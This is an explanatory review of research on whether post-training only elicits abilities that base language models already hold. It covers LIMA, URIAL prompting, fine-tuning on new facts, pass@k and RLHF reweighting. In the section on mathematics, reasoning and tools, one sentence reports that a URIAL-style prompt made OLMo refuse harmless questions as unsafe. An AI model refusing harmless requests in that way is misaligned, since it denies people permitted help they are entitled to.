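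The researchers also had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes by type. In mathematics and multi-step questions, tuning on 100 examples fixed most of the formatting errors. Reasoning errors, and calculation errors in mathematics, kept falling as the number of examples grew into the thousands. If accuracy had improved only because the model learned the format, it should have leveled off much sooner. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

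Another of their experiments shows that a judge can prefer the less accurate of two models. They tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the two copies' answers, using the same question that LIMA's human judges had seen, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy only 0.24% of the time.

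The likely reason is style, since GSM8K's solutions are terse sub-questions and calculations, while LIMA's examples teach a model to write like a chatbot. On the multi-step questions, though, GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model, 57% to 20%. People might also have judged the mathematics differently from GPT-4o. Still, the experiment shows that a model can have a high win rate and get most of the answers wrong.

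### Small and large datasets on newer models

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model, on 817 hard mathematics problems with long worked solutions. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for high school students, rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. Tuning it instead on 100,000 examples from a popular mathematics dataset lowered the score to 6.5%.

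An older Qwen model of the same size reached only 10.0% after training on the same 817 examples. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the newer model's pretraining, which included more and better mathematical text. They infer that a few good examples can bring out advanced reasoning once a model has the knowledge it needs.

This is some of the best evidence that the success of a small dataset depends on the model's earlier training. But both Qwen models had already been through post-training, and they differed in that as well as in pretraining. The 817 problems came from a pool of tens of millions, and some of the solutions came from DeepSeek's R1, a stronger reasoning model. After tuning, the model wrote longer answers and checked its own work more often. It is hard to say whether that counts as a new format or a new capability, and the original hypothesis doesn't settle it.

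Larger datasets can do better still. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1.2 million examples of worked reasoning, and its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 8.0% to 53.3%. Tuning the same model on LIMO's 817 examples worked less well. A smaller model might need more examples than the 32-billion-parameter one Ye and colleagues used, but 817 were clearly too few to get the full benefit of tuning.

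Research on agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer, has also had mixed results. *LIMI* (2025) reports that a model tuned on 78 carefully chosen examples scored 73.5% on the AgencyBench test, while a model tuned on 10,000 examples from another dataset scored 47.8%. But in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy kept rising up to their largest dataset of 100,000 examples. Tuning Qwen3-32B on that dataset raised its average score over seven benchmarks from 22.8% to 44.8%.

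The choice of examples mattered a great deal here too. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources of tasks, using 10,000 examples from each. A model trained on the top-ranked source scored 32% on a set of software problems, and one trained on the bottom-ranked source scored 0%. In the largest runs, repeating the best few sources brought diminishing returns, so they added new ones for variety. LIMA had also found that variety and quality mattered, but it missed the benefits of quantity, perhaps because its measure of helpfulness could not detect them.

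### Why counting examples doesn't settle the dispute

Raghavendra and colleagues tested a somewhat stronger version of the hypothesis. In their version, pretraining supplies a model's knowledge "entirely", where Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely". They also took the corollary to mean that a few examples can "saturate" performance on a task, while the original corollary was only that they could tune a model "sufficiently". Their results refute the stronger corollary for mathematics, but whether they refute the original depends on what counts as sufficient.

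Even steady improvement doesn't show that tuning added an ability. Suppose a model has a 36% chance of solving each problem in a test. In 16 independent attempts, it would solve any given problem at least once with probability 1 − 0.64¹⁶, or about 99.9%. If more tuning raises its chance per attempt to 48%, it has become more reliable at problems it could already solve, which is elicitation. But if the model had always solved 36% of the problems and never solved the others, a rise in its score to 48% would mean that it could solve new ones.

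Raghavendra and colleagues measured accuracy on a single attempt, which would be the same in both cases. They also left worked examples out of the prompts, so some of the base models' failures could have come from not knowing what kind of answer to give. Models that started out better at a task stayed ahead at every amount of tuning data, which suggests that pretraining still mattered a lot.

The corollary therefore needs the extra assumption that bringing out an existing ability takes little data. This seems true for assistant style, but making a long chain of reasoning reliable might take thousands of examples even if the model could already produce every step. Someone who thinks capabilities come from pretraining could accept the power law and give up the corollary.

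It is also unsafe to draw the opposite inference, that a model must already have had a skill if a few examples are enough to teach it. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) had models write programs that transform colored grids, using a specialized language with 119 basic functions. Before tuning, the models could not do the task at all. The researchers tuned Qwen3-8B on 450 examples that each used a single function, then tested it on 500 tasks that required combining two. It failed all of them, even with 512 attempts at each.

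When the training data also included 100 examples that combined two functions, the model solved about 18% of the new tasks at least once in 64 attempts. With 250 such examples, it solved 34%. But when a single function could have done the same job as the two combined in the examples, the model solved at most 1% of the tasks.

If a skill is something a model can do in a practical number of attempts, then 100 examples created one here. The model may already have been able to combine functions in ordinary programming languages, so the new skill could have relied heavily on older ones. Still, the result weakens the argument from LIMA's 30 dialogues. The ability to converse plausibly came from pretraining, since the web contains so much conversation, but the small number of examples doesn't prove it.

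### Teaching a model new facts

Facts are a simpler case than skills, because researchers can check whether a model can answer a question correctly before they tune it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did this with a base version of Google's PaLM 2. They asked it each question 170 times, varying the worked examples in the prompt. If it never gave the right answer, they classified the fact as unknown.

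They then tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown ones much more slowly, and the more of them it learned, the worse it did on other questions. A simple formula captured most of the variation in test accuracy:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known facts the model had learned to answer correctly in tuning, divided by the total number of training examples, and U is the same fraction for unknown facts. Learning new facts thus hurt the model about as much as practicing known ones helped it. In the most extreme case, the researchers tuned the model only on unknown facts until it had memorized them all. It then correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions whose answers it had known most firmly, down from 95.6% earlier in the same training.

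*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes one possible explanation from earlier work, which is that after a model learns a new fact, the answer can become more likely even where it is irrelevant. Gekhman and colleagues found two ways to limit the damage. Stopping training early helped because the model had by then learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" also helped. Further training then no longer lowered accuracy on the questions the model answered, though it declined to answer more than 40% of the questions.

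How well a model learns new facts from tuning depends heavily on how researchers present them. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) first found a contrast that seems to support the superficial alignment hypothesis. When they tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write in ten different tones, another model matched its answers to the right tone 96% of the time. But when they tuned it on 259 Wikipedia articles about events after its pretraining, it correctly answered only 11% of questions about them.

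They then ran about 4,000 more experiments to find out why. Facts about the real world were not much harder to teach than facts about a character the model was meant to play. Question-and-answer pairs worked much better than articles, and numbers were harder to teach than categories. The first experiment had put facts at a disadvantage because it used articles full of dates and statistics, and required the model to learn hundreds of facts but only one tone at a time. The models still had trouble using new facts in multi-step reasoning, even after training on similar problems.

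Raghavendra and colleagues ran a smaller test with Llama 3 8B and 100 news events that happened after its pretraining. For each event they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and one that needed another step, such as who that artist's father is. Tuning the base model on the direct questions and their answers raised its accuracy on those same questions from 8% to 65%. Training it on descriptions of the events raised accuracy to only 35%, which again suggests that question-and-answer pairs work better.

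Raghavendra and colleagues also tested a model that they had already tuned to reason in steps, using older facts. After tuning on the new events, it answered 55% of the two-step questions, compared with 37% for the base model. They concluded that tuning for reasoning helps a model take in new knowledge. But this model already scored higher before it saw the new facts, at 27% against 12%. Learning the events added 28 points to its score and 25 to the base model's, a negligible difference on 100 questions. Its advantage was much clearer when the researchers put the relevant event in the prompt, which raised its score from 27% to 71% and the base model's from 12% to 34%. Tuning for reasoning seems to have improved the model's ability to use information more than its ability to store it.

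So tuning can add facts, but not very reliably, and the model may get worse at recalling others. This supports the hypothesis's claim that knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining, at least for ordinary amounts of tuning.

The claim that tuning teaches only style and format is less well supported. Gekhman and colleagues tuned a model on datasets of the same size, with the same kinds of question, that differed only in how well the model already knew the answers. When tuned on facts it knew firmly, the model correctly answered 60.1% of test questions about facts it had previously recalled only some of the time. When tuned on facts it had recalled only some of the time, it correctly answered 69.9% of those questions, and it did almost as well on firmly known facts as it had after the other tuning. The format was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Tuning had made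 the model better at recalling facts from pretraining, which is elicitation, but involves more than learning a format.

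## Assistant behaviour from models that were never instruction-tuned

LIMA used only 1,000 examples, but training on them still changed the model's parameters. If tuning mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining, a good prompt might turn a base model into an assistant without further training, and training on something other than instructions might also work. Researchers have tried both, and both work better than one might expect.

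### How often a base model agrees with its tuned version

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the effects of tuning one token at a time. They compared the base model Llama 2 7B with Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had tuned with both examples and RLHF. Their method had four steps:

1. The chat model answers a prompt, always choosing the token it considers most probable.
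2. The base model receives the same prompt and the chat model's answer up to some point.
3. The researchers rank all the tokens in the vocabulary by how probable the base model considers each one as the next token.
4. They find the chat model's actual choice in that ranking, then move on to the next position and repeat.

Across 1,000 prompts, the chat model's token was ranked first by the base model 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. Lin and colleagues called positions where the token fell outside the top three "shifted". These made up 5% to 8% of positions in each of three pairs of base and tuned models. In two of the pairs, the tuned model had gone through instruction tuning but not RLHF.

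Most of the shifted tokens related to style or safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "Remember", "cannot" and "sorry". Most of the facts were in the unshifted tokens. In an answer about Chihuahuas, for example, the breed's name, weight and length were largely what the base model would have written next. The two models differed most at the start of an answer. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches a model to write like an assistant, using knowledge it already has.

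### Why a few tokens can matter a great deal

This method helps the base model a lot, because at every position it continues text that the chat model wrote. After "Thank you for asking! The", almost any language model would go on to answer the question. Without that opening, the base model might have written a second question instead. So the 77.7% measures how well a base model continues an assistant's answer, not how often it would write one.

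Small differences also add up. If the disagreements fell at random, a base model that always picked its most likely token would match the chat model for 20 tokens in a row only 0.6% of the time (0.777²⁰), though a different answer can still be good. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, compare this to chess. A weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which of the other moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

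*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, tested how much a few tokens can matter, using Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The base model wrote solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, but where the two models' probabilities differed by more than a set amount, the trained model chose the next token. Changing fewer than 4% of the tokens, about 38 per solution, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, which matched the trained model. Conversely, putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the trained model's solutions lowered its accuracy to 8%, although most of those tokens looked reasonable.

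A low count of changed tokens therefore doesn't show that tuning did little. But these changes could still be elicitation, because the base model already had the right options and selected poorly among them. It generated over 96% of each improved solution, and where the two models disagreed, the trained model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three over 90% of the time.

*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) found that a tuned model can help a large base model by supplying the crucial words, even if the tuned model is much weaker. The base model wrote the answers, and whenever it was unsure of the next token, a small tuned model supplied the next word. On 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, the base version of Llama 2 70B averaged 33.8% and the small chat model 42.5%. Together they averaged 57.9%, slightly more than the 56.7% of Llama 2 70B Chat. The small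 model wrote only about a tenth of the text, mostly openings, list numbers and phrases that led into step-by-step reasoning.

The clearest case is a test in which a model must join the last letters of several words. The base version of Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, scored 6.7%, and a tuned model with 2 billion parameters scored 4.7%. Combined, the two scored 86.0%, compared with 82.0% for the tuned version of the large model. The small model could hardly have supplied a skill it couldn't use itself, so the large model must have had most of it already. Using a larger tuned model in the combination made little difference, but using a larger base model improved the results substantially.

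### The URIAL prompt

Lin and colleagues also tried to make a base model act as an assistant by prompting alone, a method called in-context alignment. Their prompt, URIAL, begins with general instructions to be helpful, honest, safe and well organized, followed by three example questions and answers. One question asks about types of renewable energy, another asks the model to play a detective questioning a suspect, and the third asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole some money. The answers are friendly, and two contain numbered lists. In the answer to the torture question, the assistant declines to help and suggests talking to someone or going to the police. The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens and stays the same for every user.

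The researchers tested URIAL on 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 graded 800 of the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT graded the other 200 for safety. With a simple template and no examples, the base version of Llama 2 70B averaged 3.33. URIAL raised that to 4.74, a little above the 4.67 of Llama 2 70B Chat and close to GPT-4's 4.8. Mistral 7B, a small model, scored 4.63 with URIAL and 4.44 after its developer's instruction tuning. The weaker Llama 2 7B scored slightly lower with URIAL (4.33) than after tuning (4.47).

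The style of the examples seems to have mattered most. With three plainly written examples and no general instructions, Llama 2 7B scored 3.18. Choosing examples similar to each new question from a collection of 800,000 gave a score of 3.72, well below the score with URIAL's three fixed examples.

URIAL also raised Llama 2 70B's grade for factual accuracy from 3.78 to 4.65. Three examples can't teach a model the facts it needs for hundreds of unrelated questions, so any real gain in accuracy must have come from pretraining. Some of the increase in the grade may only reflect style, as with the models that imitated ChatGPT. People agreed with the automatic judge in 87.8% of comparisons between pairs of answers, but those imitations had impressed people too, so this agreement doesn't rule out an effect of style.

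### A harder test of prompting

Llama 2 70B turned out to be one of URIAL's best cases. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried the prompt on more base models, including GPT-4's, which OpenAI let them use. They are the same team that tuned models on Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses. Their test was MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades both replies out of 10. These are some of the results:

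| Model | First reply: URIAL / tuned | Second reply: URIAL / tuned | Average: URIAL / tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 | 6.67 / 6.85 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 | 7.11 / 7.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 | 6.40 / 8.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 / 8.78 | 7.14 / 8.25 | 7.71 / 8.52 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 | 6.50 / 8.99 |

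URIAL nearly matched tuning for the first two models, which Lin and colleagues had also tested, but did much worse for the others. For GPT-4, about four-fifths of the gap between URIAL and tuning came from the second reply. URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions, so the base model had no pattern to copy. When Zhao and colleagues added follow-ups to the three examples, Llama 3.1 8B's grade for the second reply rose from 5.31 to 6.44, which closed nearly half the gap to the tuned version's 7.73.

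The scores for first replies are harder to explain. Meta's tuned 70-billion-parameter model improved from 7.37 to 8.96 between Llama 2 and Llama 3, while the base model with URIAL only improved from 7.61 to 7.71. Meta's newer post-training may have added something that wasn't in the base model, or Llama 3 may have learned more in pretraining and three examples were too few to bring it out.

The researchers then tried to improve the prompt by adding more examples from a high-quality dataset. This helped at first, but the grades stopped rising after 10 to 30 examples, even though Llama 3.1 8B had room for more than 200. Choosing examples carefully worked better. They tried 100 candidates for a fourth example and kept the best, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's grade for the first reply from 6.95 to 7.61. Two more examples brought it to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the tuned model. So much of the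 original gap came from the prompt, although the researchers picked these examples using MT-Bench itself, which may have inflated the gain.

They also compared prompting with instruction tuning on examples from the same dataset. With up to 50 examples, Mistral 7B v0.2's first replies scored almost the same with either method. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed 2,000 or more to catch up with the best prompt. Tuning also improved second replies, even though none of the examples had a follow-up question. Adding the same examples to the prompt made second replies worse. Tuning apparently taught the models something more general than the pattern of the examples.

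Some of URIAL's success came from how Lin and colleagues picked each token, rather than from its examples. They always took the most probable token, after lowering the probability of tokens that had already appeared. With these settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 for its first replies, compared with 7.00 with URIAL and 8.06 after tuning. Choosing tokens more randomly made the base model much worse but hardly affected the tuned one. So one effect of tuning is to make good answers probable enough that a model still writes them when its tokens are chosen with some randomness.

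### Training on answers without questions

When Zhao and colleagues removed the questions from URIAL's examples and kept only the answers, Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.83 for first replies, almost the same as with the full prompt. When they kept only the questions, it scored 4.48, well below the 6.25 it got with no examples. The model seems to have needed examples of good answers, but not the questions they answered.

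Hewitt and colleagues found much the same thing with training. They deleted the instructions from LIMA's examples and tuned Llama 2 7B on the responses alone. Another language model then compared its answers with those of a copy tuned on the full examples, with a correction for length. The model tuned only on responses won 43.3% of the time, and the untuned base model won 2.4%. Results were similar for OLMo 7B, at 43.7% and 4.7%, and its developers had not deliberately included instruction data in its pretraining.

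Fewer than 10% of LIMA's responses begin by repeating what the user asked, as assistants often do, and removing those openings made no real difference. This suggests that the result did not depend on answers revealing the questions.

To explain the result, the researchers suggest that a base model has already learned which answer goes with which instruction, but gives something else, such as another question, a higher probability than any answer. To test this, they checked how often a model gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than a response to some other instruction. The base version of Llama 2 7B did so 80.4% of the time and the tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo 7B the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%, so tuning didn't improve this ability in either model. The ability is fairly basic, though. The wrong response was usually about a different subject, so a model could do well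 by matching topics, without being able to tell a correct answer from a false one about the same subject.

Even the responses don't have to be the right kind. Hewitt and colleagues tuned copies of the two base models on a single narrow task, then gave them ordinary instructions. These are their win rates against models tuned on LIMA's full examples:

| Training data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
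| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 571 poems, with their titles as prompts | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 374 short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model tuned only on poems still wrote a normal prose answer when researchers asked it how US states got their names. The models tuned on mathematics also gave ordinary answers to most questions, but often ended them with the four hash marks and a number that close every solution in that dataset. Only the model tuned on chess games failed to answer normally. It answered the question about state names with a list of moves, perhaps because nearly all games open in one of a few ways and the model learned to start with those whatever the prompt.

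None of these models was as good as one tuned on LIMA's examples, and one of them generated the false claim that Kentucky was named after a Colonel James Kent.

### Three handwritten rules

Hewitt and colleagues' last experiment used no training. They wrote three rules that raise or lower the probabilities of Llama 2 7B's next tokens:

- The longer the answer gets, the more probable it becomes that the model ends it.
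- Fifteen tokens become more or less probable throughout. For example, the model becomes less likely to write "I" or "We", because the base model often used them to begin a mistaken refusal.
- Any token that has already appeared in the answer becomes less probable.

Each rule gives every token a score, and the new probabilities are

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · exp(r(w, x)) / Z(x)

where w is a possible next token, x is the text so far, r is the sum of the three scores, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal result of RLHF has the same form, with a reward model's score for a whole response in place of r.

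With these rules, Llama 2 7B won 24.4% of comparisons with the model tuned on LIMA's examples, about ten times as many as without them. Removing the rule about ending cut the win rate to 10.4%, and removing either of the other two also lowered it. The researchers adjusted the rules by hand on a separate set of prompts, so the rules do carry some information about good answers. But they contain no facts and don't explain how to read an instruction, so the model must have learned that in pretraining.

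This is also a partial answer to the objection about chess programs, because some of the changes that help a model follow everyday instructions are simple enough to write down in a few lines. But the rules don't produce a good assistant. The researchers show three sample answers without selecting the best ones, and admit that only one, about how to play kickball, is really good.

### Base models from 2025 and 2026

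Newer base models can behave even more like assistants, but it is harder to know why. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with no examples or template. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every one. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model behind R1, tried least often, but did so more often when given a template for a conversation between a user and an assistant.

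Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included questions joined to their answers, and *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also attributes the models' instruction-following ability to synthetic pretraining data. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that recent base models such as Llama may have learned from other language models' outputs. The older OLMo 7B is therefore a better test of what models can learn from ordinary text.

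Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, also found large differences between base models. They trained a second model to predict how good an answer would be, and used it to adjust the base model's choice of tokens where the base model was most uncertain. Adjusting as few as 20% of the tokens was enough for Qwen3 base models to match or beat their tuned versions in some tests. Llama models started much further behind. On a scale where higher is better, the base version of Llama 3.2 1B rose from −18.0 to −8.5 with adjustments at every token, while Qwen3 1.7B scored 1.8 without any.

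Post-training still supplies parts of the format. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3 1.7B produced gibberish when the prompt contained the special markers that separate a user's message from the assistant's, so the prompts had to be plain text. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave base models three worked examples because they did not follow instructions reliably without any.

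The assistant's character may come largely from pretraining. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity associated with the assistant in the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. It then strengthened that pattern in the base models and had them complete sentences about their own purpose and traits. The base models tended to write as helpful human characters. The paper infers that post-training builds mainly on such characters and later adds other associations, such as being an AI. If so, a prompt like URIAL works by getting the base model to write as someone it can already imitate.

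### Mathematics, reasoning and tools

This is strong evidence that base models can already follow everyday instructions, and that tuning mostly makes them do so reliably. The evidence is weaker for harder tasks. Lin and colleagues found that open models, including those using URIAL, were still weak at mathematics and coding, and wrote that tuning may be necessary for these tasks and for agents.

Fei and colleagues tried the URIAL approach on their 11 tests, and compared it with their own method of borrowing words from a small tuned model:

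| Base model | Base model alone | With a URIAL-style prompt | With words from a small tuned model | Fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 33.8% | 47.6% | 57.9% | 56.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12.4% | 59.8% | 70.3% | 74.4% |
| OLMo 7B | 28.9% | 16.2% | 40.8% | 39.2% |

For the first two models, the prompt achieved 60% and 76% of the gain from full tuning. It made OLMo worse because the model began refusing harmless questions as unsafe. On open-ended requests, though, the prompt did about as well as the borrowed words. The borrowed words show that the models already had much of the reasoning that this prompt failed to bring out. If Fei and colleagues had tested only the prompt, they might have concluded that tuning taught the models that reasoning.

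Base models also do badly at using software tools, though they have some of the information they need. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) tested four base models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families on requests that called for a particular tool. The models wrote the right tool's name only 2% to 10% of the time, but the researchers could identify the right tool from the models' internal activity 61% to 82% of the time. Tuning may mainly need to connect that information to the output. Naming a tool is only the first step in using it, so the result doesn't show that a base model could carry out a long task.

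A base model's failure can also depend entirely on the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five sets of mathematics problems, using several prompt formats. It averaged 38.2% with no template, 23.8% with four worked examples, and 0.0% with the template that DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero, an early version of R1. Someone who had tried only the R1-Zero template would have concluded that the model couldn't do mathematics and that any later improvement came from training.

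## What it means to say that a base model already had an ability

A language model gives almost every string of text some probability above zero, so the claim that a base model "could have produced" a good answer is nearly always true and almost uninformative. An untrained model that treats all 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary as equally likely would write a particular 200-token proof with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. That is above zero, but nobody would say that the model can prove the theorem. Anyone who claims that tuning only brought out an existing ability needs a stricter definition of having an ability.

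### Four senses of having an ability

People who say that a base model already had an ability may mean any of four things:

- The model shows the ability by default, when a user simply makes a request.
- It shows the ability when someone prompts it well.
- It succeeds at least once in a large number of attempts.
- It can learn the ability from a few examples.

A model can have an ability but show it only with some prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, could do mathematics with some templates around the question and not with others. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) found that Codex, a family of OpenAI models trained on public code, wrote worse code when the prompt opened with three subtly buggy solutions than when it opened with three correct ones. The gap was wider for larger models, and telling the model to write correct code helped only a little. Codex was continuing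 the prompt in the same style, so its default behavior understated what it could do.

The same paper proposed a broad definition of "capable", under which a model is capable of a task if prompting, or training on far less data than pretraining used, can get it to perform the task. The technique must also be one that "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities". This condition makes the definition circular for our purposes, because it assumes that we can already tell latent capabilities from new ones.

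*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead treats a capability as absent if the model needs training to acquire it, and as latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out. A model has a capability if its average performance over many questions and prompts is well above a baseline and survives small changes in wording. These definitions are clearer, but they make a model's abilities depend partly on how good people are at prompting. For example, a few borrowed words brought out reasoning in Llama 2 70B that the URIAL-style prompt did not.

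### Success in many attempts

Where a computer can check the answers, researchers often measure ability with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@100 of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The pass@100 for a whole test is the average over its problems.

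In practice nobody knows p. For Codex, the researchers generated n = 200 programs per problem, counted the number c that passed the tests, and calculated

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the 200 are all wrong. If two of the 200 are correct, this gives a pass@100 of 75%. Putting the observed rate of 1% into the simpler formula would give 63%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

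The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of a set of 164 programming problems in one attempt and 72.3% within 100. On one of the problems, each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, which gives about a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Results also depend on temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. For a smaller Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt but 0.8 for 100, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one.

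Measuring ability by repeated sampling ignores the difficulty of recognizing the right answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* describes pass@k as the result when an oracle that knows the tests picks the best sample. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra tuning, wrote at least one correct program in 100 attempts for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers instead picked the program with the highest average log-probability per token, it was correct for 44.5% of the problems, not much better than the 37.7% for a single attempt. A user with no way to check the programs would have lost most of the benefit of the extra attempts.

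Guessing also inflates the score. Sixteen random guesses at a multiple-choice question with four options will include the right one 99% of the time. Even on the AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. Programs are much harder to guess, but wrong ones can pass a weak set of tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added stricter tests to the problems that Codex had attempted, and the scores of the models it evaluated fell by up to 19.3% at k = 1 and 28.9% at k = 100. The larger drop at k = 100 makes sense, since every extra attempt is another chance for a wrong program to pass the weaker tests.

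### Accessible support

Li and Liu try to make "already had" precise with the idea of accessible support, the set of behaviors that a model can practically produce within finite budgets. The budgets cover sampling, search, further training and how far the model may move from its starting point. Training that makes behaviors within this set more reliable is elicitation, and training that changes the set is creation. They describe four regimes:

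- **Demonstration-covered elicitation.** The model already produces the behavior under ordinary sampling, and training stabilizes it. Much of instruction following, formatting and style can belong here.
- **Tail reweighting.** The behavior is rare in a single attempt but turns up in many, and training makes it common.
- **Barrier-crossing discovery.** Success requires a run of unlikely intermediate steps, as in long reasoning or the use of several tools in sequence, and ordinary sampling rarely gets through all of them. Training has to come with something that changes how the model generates its attempts, such as search, rewards for useful steps or feedback from tools.
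- **Unsupported.** No example or attempt comes near the behavior, so the model has nothing to imitate and no success to reinforce. It needs new information, a different architecture or better pretraining.

Tail reweighting, which makes a model's rare outputs more common, can look like the creation of a new ability. Reinforcement learning might beat ordinary instruction tuning only because a checker picked out the model's rare successes. Li and Liu say it is fairer to compare reinforcement learning with instruction tuning on those same successes. They think reinforcement learning can help create capabilities, but they attribute this to the search, interaction or new information that accompanies the reward.

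They also admit that there is no single measure of accessible support, which depends on the model, the sampling method, the criterion for success and the amount of computation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, set numerical thresholds for a similar idea. They count a problem as unsolvable for a model if its chance of success per attempt is below 2.3%, and as solvable if the chance is at least 12.5%. The lower threshold comes from a statistical rule of thumb that if 128 attempts all fail, we can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 3/128. The upper threshold is one in eight, so eight attempts produce one correct answer on average. Problems in between count as transitional, so that an occasional lucky guess doesn't count as an ability.

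Any such limits are partly arbitrary. By this definition, a model can't solve a problem that it gets right 1% of the time, yet 300 attempts would include at least one correct answer 95% of the time. Those attempts might cost very little for a programmer who can check the answers automatically. Someone who needs to trust a single answer would hardly call even a 12.5% chance of success an ability. The same training run can therefore count as creating an ability if the base model is allowed ten attempts, but as eliciting one if it is allowed 1,000.

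### How training can make a rare behavior common

The ideal result of RLHF tilts a model's original probabilities towards high reward, and this reweighting alone can produce a very large gain. The formula follows from the objective, which for one prompt is to find the probabilities π that maximize

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where the sums run over all possible responses y, r is the reward, π₀ is the model before this training and β sets the cost of moving away from it. Raising the probability of one response by a tiny amount changes the total at the rate

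r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π₀(y)) − β

The probabilities must add up to one, so anything added to one response has to come from another. At the best possible π, no such move helps, which means that this rate must be the same number for every response. Call that number c, set the expression equal to it and solve for π(y):

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β) · exp(−c / β − 1)

The last factor is the same for every response, so the tuned probability is proportional to the original probability times exp(r/β). For any two responses a and b, the shared factor cancels:

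π(a) / π(b) = (π₀(a) / π₀(b)) · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

Suppose that β is 0.1 and that a model behaves well 0.1% of the time and badly the other 99.9%. The good behavior starts out behind by a factor of 999, and the natural logarithm of 999 is about 6.9, so it draws level once its reward is about 0.69 higher. The change around that point is steep:

| Lead in reward | Probability of the good behavior after training |
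|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 12.9% |
| 0.69 | about 50% |
| 1.0 | 95.7% |

With a lead of 1.0, a test that allows one attempt per question would show good behavior rising from 0.1% to 95.7%, which looks like a new ability. But the original model had a 63% chance of behaving well at least once in 1,000 attempts, so by that standard the whole gain is elicitation.

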